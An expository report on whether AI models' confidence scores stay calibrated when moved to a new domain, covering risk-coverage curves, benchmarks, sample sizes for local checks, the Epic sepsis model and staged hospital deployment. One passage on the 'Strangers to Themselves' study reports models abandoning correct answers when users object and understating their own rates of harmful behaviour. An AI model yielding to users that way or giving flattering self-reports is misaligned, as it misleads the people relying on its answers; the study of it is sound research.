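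The kind of task may explain the conflict. Fitting every clue in the question is good evidence that a research answer is right, but an agent that can't run a program can judge it only by how the code looks. On Kale's logic puzzles, asking for confidence afterwards also improved calibration in one model and worsened it in another, so a cross-domain test should measure confidence both before and after the task in every domain.

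A model can also be allowed to decline. This turns its confidence into a decision, which depends on what errors cost. If a wrong answer costs L, declining costs D and a right answer costs nothing, answering is better when

confidence > 1 − D / L

Afrin and Shihab set the penalty for a wrong answer (L) at 1 and the penalty for declining (D) at 0.5, so the confidence cut-off for answering is 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the penalty for declining, the cut-off is 90%. A model that seldom declines may have poor self-knowledge, or it may act as if the penalty for errors were small. To tell these apart, the tester has to state the penalties in the prompt and vary them.

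A badly chosen cut-off can make useful confidence scores look worthless. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) applied a validity check to the scores from the 33 models in Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. The median model gave 91% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, so a cut-off of 50 put nearly all answers in the same group, and 24 models failed the check. With cut-offs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 models passed.

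### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the results of every possible cut-off. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and keeps only the top share. Coverage is the share kept, and risk is the error rate among the answers kept:

risk at coverage c = wrong answers in the most confident share c / all answers in that share

The table shows three points on the curve for ten answers, six of them right, under the three patterns of confidence from the first section's table. Where answers have equal confidence, the choice among them is random.

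| Coverage | Five at 90% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | All ten at 60% | Right ones at 95%, wrong ones at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A flat curve means confidence doesn't help the user choose which answers to accept. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a correction that preserves the ranking can't improve it.

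Pooling misleads here too. For the model that gives 90% in the easy domain and 30% in the hard one, the pooled curve looks excellent only because keeping the more confident half of the answers discards the hard domain, which cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Within each domain the curve is flat, with a risk of 10% in the easy one and 70% in the hard one.

Even if a model has a good risk-coverage curve in both domains, the same confidence cut-off can fall at a different point on each curve. Suppose a hospital accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence because this covers half its drug questions at a risk of 10%. On contracts, the same cut-off might cover 80% of questions at a risk of 40%. The tester should therefore report the coverage and risk that the source domain's cut-off produces in each target domain, alongside the curve.

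### Comparing the model with an outside predictor

A model's confidence can predict its accuracy in a new domain even if the model has no self-knowledge. Long calculations and rare terms make a question hard for most models, so another model could use them just as well to predict errors. To control for this, researchers can give the model and an outside predictor the same record of the model's past answers and the same new questions, then test whether the model predicts its own results more accurately.

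In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well, which weakens these figures as evidence about self-knowledge. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

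Xiao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the graded answers of eight models. This general predictor worked well for models whose answers were not in its training data, but less well on a new dataset. There it still had a higher AUROC than a predictor trained on that dataset, but it needed recalibration with 5% of the new data to match that predictor's ECE. This result fits the idea that the signal is general but its relation to accuracy differs between domains. In a test of selective answering with a permitted risk of 5%, the general predictor gave 30% higher coverage than Llama 3 70B's own token probabilities.

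An outside predictor can do well because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They therefore compared probes on the questions where only one of the two models was right. A probe of the model's own hidden states beat the best outside probe by about 5% on factual questions, but had no advantage on mathematical ones. Self-knowledge may exist in one domain and not in another, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so this comparison has to be repeated in every domain.

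In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar applied the control to behaviour. They measured, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and how this rate varies between exam subjects. Models and outside predictors then estimated the rates. The table shows the average correlation between estimated and measured rates over nine evaluations, with 12 model configurations from six developers.

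| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's past record | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's past record | An outside model, about it | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
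| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

Given the same record, the outside model did better than the model itself, and a model's statements about itself were no more accurate than its statements about AI in general. Models also estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

Most of these results concern how a model behaves rather than whether its answers are right. One of the nine evaluations covers capability in different exam subjects. In that evaluation, when given the exact questions, a model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. But largely the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a single model, so there was almost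 nothing for self-knowledge to predict.

Some evidence does suggest that models have self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour help others predict what it will do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. This test also concerns behaviour, and an explanation may reveal more than a single confidence score does.

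It doesn't matter to the pharmacist where a useful percentage comes from. If an outside predictor separates right contract answers from wrong ones better than the assistant does, the developer should display the outside predictor's figure. Comparing the two matters more for claims about the model, because if the assistant predicts its own correctness no better than the outside predictor does, the developer can't attribute good confidence estimates to introspection.

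### AwarenessBench and ConfidenceBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure parts of self-knowledge in many models. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 abilities, from social reasoning to planning, two of which are relevant here. The tests of these two abilities use 453 difficult questions, 198 from GPQA and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. For "meta-evaluation", the model answers and states its confidence, and its score is 1 − ECE. For "knowledge boundary", the model answers a question, then says in a separate conversation whether it can solve it. It scores a point if what it says matches whether its answer was correct.

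Neither the meta-evaluation score nor the knowledge boundary score requires the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always states its average accuracy gets a perfect meta-evaluation score. One that answers 30% of the questions correctly and always says it can't solve them scores 70% on knowledge boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues combined the two question sets because GPQA tends to produce high confidence and Humanity's Last Exam low confidence. Combining them covers more of the confidence scale, but calibration may differ between the two sets.

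The researchers tested 18 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and 36 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models across the 15 abilities, at 66.1 out of 100. On a smaller set of questions, the averages for engineers, doctoral students and high-school students ranged from 62.7 to 66.7, compared with 57.9 for the median model. Even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness. The self-awareness gap is partly an artefact, because that score includes recognising one's own writing, and the researchers gave every human participant 100% on this after three people made no mistakes in a pilot.

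ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, scores stated confidence with the Brier score. Its questions fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of exact words from books, and unknowable facts such as the colour of the kiosk in Madrid. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 15 models, answering 82.7% of questions correctly, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, with a lower ECE than any model, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

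The benchmark treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so models can't improve their scores by excluding hard questions. Most refusals were models declining to reproduce text from copyrighted books, which has nothing to do with self-knowledge. The rule is also fairly generous, since a model that refused everything would average 0.1875, a better score than five of the 15 models achieved.

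ConfidenceBench, LifeEval and AwarenessBench don't test whether calibration transfers between domains. ConfidenceBench reports results for each group of questions, which shows where confidence is poor, and LifeEval does something similar for levels of difficulty. But nobody fitted confidence on three of ConfidenceBench's groups and tested it on the fourth. The answers already collected would be enough for that test. The same test on AwarenessBench would first require separate results for its two question sets.

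### A missing experiment with people

All these tests concern the model. To learn whether people are misled when they move to a new domain, researchers would have to show them a system in one domain and then have them decide when to rely on it in another. Earlier experiments tested parts of this, but none combined a change of domain with confidence that stops matching accuracy, so the design below is a proposal.

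Participants would first see 50 answers in one domain, each with the system's confidence, and learn after each one whether it was right. In Li and Steyvers' colour experiment, 50 rounds were enough for most people to learn how to interpret a miscalibrated system's confidence. Participants would then move to a second domain, where they would accept or decline each answer without feedback. They would gain one point for accepting a right answer, lose two for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for declining. Accepting would therefore raise their expected score only if the answer had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

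The researchers would randomly decide, for each participant, which domain comes first and how accurate the 90% answers are in each domain. The last column shows the average result per 90% answer for a participant who interprets the percentage in the second domain as she learned to in the first.

| 90% answers right in first domain | 90% answers right in second domain | Result in second domain |
|---|---|---|
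| 90% | 90% | Accepts and gains 0.7 points |
| 90% | 60% | Accepts and loses 0.2 points |
| 60% | 90% | Declines and misses 0.7 points |
| 60% | 60% | Declines and avoids losing 0.2 points |

Two groups could start in different first domains and then see identical answers in the same second domain. Any difference in how often they accept those answers must come from the first domain. A third group that starts in the second domain would show how people read the percentages without any prior experience. The answers could come from a real model, with pairs of domains taken from its source-by-target table, including the pair with the worst result.

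Participants should rate their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves before the first answer in the new domain. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people gave both ratings before and after planning problems, and those who asked the AI system for advice became more confident in it. A rating taken only at the end would mix the trust and confidence people brought from the first domain with the effects of the second. Half of each group could also see the label "not tested in this domain", to test whether it stops people from carrying their trust across.

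## How to check a model in the domain where it will be used

Testing a model across many domains shows how often its confidence remains reliable when the subject changes, but not whether it will be reliable for one hospital's supplier contracts. To find that out, someone has to ask the model real contract questions and have a lawyer mark the answers. This check is valid even if the reliability of the model's confidence on drug questions doesn't carry over to contracts at all. But the marked questions must resemble the ones people will ask later, so the hospital should draw them at random from real questions instead of writing convenient ones.

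### How many answers to mark

Suppose the assistant gives some contract answers 95% confidence, and the hospital wants to know whether 95% of them are right or only 90%. If a share p of n marked answers is right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy extends on either side of p by about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, n = 0.09 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 138, so the lawyer has to mark roughly 140 answers. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

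Even 140 answers is a fairly small sample. If the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy will be above 90% about half the time, and the interval will then usually include 95%. A test that detects the shortfall four times in five needs about 185 answers. These figures count only answers given at 95% confidence. If one contract answer in three gets that confidence, the hospital has to ask about 555 questions, although the lawyer has to mark only the 185 answers that count.

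Checking the whole range of confidence takes more data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts which covid patients will deteriorate. They made the model perfectly calibrated, but for patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies. A check with only 100 patients could therefore make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

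Riley and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise estimate requires 347 patients for this model's AUROC and 949 for its calibration slope. The calibration slope is the value of *a* that Platt scaling would find in the new data, and it is 1 for a calibrated model. A hospital that will act only on answers above one confidence threshold needs fewer patients, because it only needs to know the accuracy of those answers.

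Fitting a correction to a model's confidence takes far less data than checking whether the correction worked. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, 16 marked answers from the target domain were enough to improve most judges' confidence. But an accuracy of 90% measured on 16 answers has a margin of error of about 15 points.

### Errors too rare to see

A model that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If its true error rate is e, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% for error rates up to about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after 100 answers without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%, and showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. A hospital that wants to allow one error in the test needs about 475 answers to show the same, and should decide how many errors to allow before the test starts.

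Good models often fail a test that requires 300 right answers in a row. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing.

Checking for rare, serious errors requires a much larger test. Suppose one contract answer in 1,000 would lead the hospital to end a contract that it can't replace. A test of 300 answers would contain no such error 74% of the time, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 answers with no such error. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each answer, 3,000 answers would take 750 hours, compared with 75 hours for 300.

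Testing more of the risky cases can help. If all the disastrous errors involved contracts that renew automatically, and 5% of the questions were about such contracts, an overall rate of one in 1,000 would mean a rate of 2% among those questions. About 150 of them answered without a disastrous error would then be enough. This works only if the hospital already knows where the disastrous errors occur.

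Experts also make mistakes when they mark answers. A lawyer who wrongly rejects 2% of right answers would mark about six of 300 answers wrong even if all 300 were right, so a second lawyer should review every answer marked wrong. A lawyer is less likely to make the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer because it reads well, if she writes down her own answer before she sees the assistant's.

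### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a local check comes from medicine. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that uses medical records to score each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was an older, much narrower system than a chat assistant. It used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and predicted only sepsis.

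*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, and calibration was also poor. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so an alert gave doctors fairly little information.

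Some of the gap came from different definitions of success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Hospitals need warnings before their doctors act, so the Michigan figure was more useful to them.

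The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (12% of cases) and highest at the two where sepsis was least common (under 5%).

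Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company now recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients.

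| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC was close to Epic's own figures. But no single threshold would have suited all four sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory many more false alarms. No site used the model without local tuning, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

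### Evidence for a stated use

Regulators in the United States and the European Union also tie evidence about an AI system to a particular use. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of drugs and biological products, centers on a model's "context of use", the role the model plays in answering a specific question. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarizes the guidance as a seven-step process for establishing whether a model's output is credible in one context of use, with demands that depend on the risk.

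The draft dates from January 2025, and its future became less clear in 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. In any case, the draft covers evidence that companies submit to regulators about drugs, so it wouldn't apply to the pharmacist's assistant.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk and so must meet stricter requirements.

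Those requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out in May 2026, and the final version is planned for the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

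Both concepts are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single use. Under the FDA's approach, a developer would have to assess each context of use separately, and a chat assistant has too many to list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly useful has high-risk uses among its intended purposes unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

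This gives providers a reason to state limits clearly, but it doesn't produce evidence about each use. A company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, but the pharmacist changes the use by typing a different question. Her question about a supplier contract probably isn't in a high-risk category, so the stricter rules wouldn't require anyone to test the assistant on it.

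In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the proposal as "competency-based". If that means accepting good results on some tasks as evidence about untested ones, developers would have to show that competence and confidence carry over between tasks.

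### Introducing a model in stages

A hospital can spread the work of a local check over four stages and stop as soon as the assistant fails one.

**Past cases.** The hospital first gives the assistant old contract questions that its lawyers have already answered. Even a small sample can reveal large failures. If only 60% of the answers the assistant gives with 90% confidence are right, a sample of 20 such answers will contain at least five errors 95% of the time, compared with 4% of the time if 90% are right. Passing this stage is weaker evidence than failing it, because old records may be tidier than new questions and the law may have changed since.

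**Silent trial.** Next, the assistant answers new questions as they arrive, but the people who would act on its answers don't see them. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (2022) describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

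Silent running also keeps the model from influencing the answers it is scored against. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model after doctors had started receiving its alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders as part of its definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. In the contract case, the assistant's answers can be compared with the lawyer's own advice at little extra cost. A second lawyer can settle disagreements and check a sample of the cases where the assistant and the first lawyer agree, since both may be wrong.

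This stage has no standard pass mark. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on medical AI after development, notes that methods vary and that formal guidance is lacking. The hospital should therefore choose its own criteria before it sees the results.

**A local threshold.** If the assistant passes, staff can begin to rely on its most confident answers. Suppose the lawyers have marked 400 contract answers, and the hospital will accept an error rate of at most 10% among unchecked answers. The last column gives the highest error rate still compatible with the marks, by the same 5% standard as before.

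| Confidence threshold | Answers at or above it | Wrong | Error rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 24 | 10% | 14% |
| 90% | 160 | 8 | 5% | 9% |
| 95% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6% |

The hospital should choose a threshold of 90%, since the true error rate at 80% could well be above the limit. Staff can then rely on 160 of the 400 answers and send the rest to a lawyer. The hospital picked this threshold because it looked good on these answers, so it should confirm the error rate on new ones.

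The hospital measures the accuracy itself, so this method works even if the assistant's percentages are badly calibrated, as long as they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones in contract law.

The first two stages show whether the assistant is right, but not whether people make better decisions with it. Staff may still accept confident wrong answers that they would have caught alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out a six-stage plan for models that help choose heart drugs. Between silent running and routine use, the plan therefore includes a study of how clinicians use the model and a randomized trial.

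A new model version, a new prompt or a new collection of documents for the assistant to search can change both the model's accuracy and its pattern of confidence, so the old threshold may no longer fit. To recheck a new version, the hospital can give the marked questions to both versions and look at the answers that changed. Suppose the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects only two of the old one's errors. If the versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The hospital should add fresh questions at each recheck and keep marking a random sample of answers between updates, because the contracts can change even if the model doesn't.

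### Whether the check is worth the delay

One objection to these checks is that they are too slow and expensive. A good assistant helps nobody while a hospital tests it, and its developer may replace it before the legal review is finished. Many users don't wait for the checks. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) cites a survey of 1,000 British doctors in which 20% reported using generative AI in their practice. It also cites a finding that more than 40% of 521 medical AI devices approved by the FDA lacked clinical validation data.

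Much of the work of checking goes into models that have already passed the easier stages. Twenty old questions are usually enough to reject an assistant that is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Silent running happens while experts do work they would have done anyway, and *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends it as a step before randomized trials, which are expensive. The hospital can also reuse its marked questions for the next model, although a lawyer will have to mark any answers that differ from the old ones.

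The amount of testing can also depend on how much harm an error would do. If staff use the assistant only to find the relevant clause, which they then read themselves, a few dozen marked answers may be enough. If they act on its advice without checking it, they need the larger samples. No hospital can collect a large enough sample to test for errors that are both very rare and disastrous, so a person should keep checking the decisions where such errors could occur, however well the assistant has done.

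Sometimes a local check isn't worth doing. If the pharmacist's hospital has 20 contract questions a year, collecting 185 would take more than nine years. The developer could pool questions from many hospitals, but Epic's model shows that a pooled result may not hold at each one. With so few questions, sending every contract to the lawyer is cheaper.
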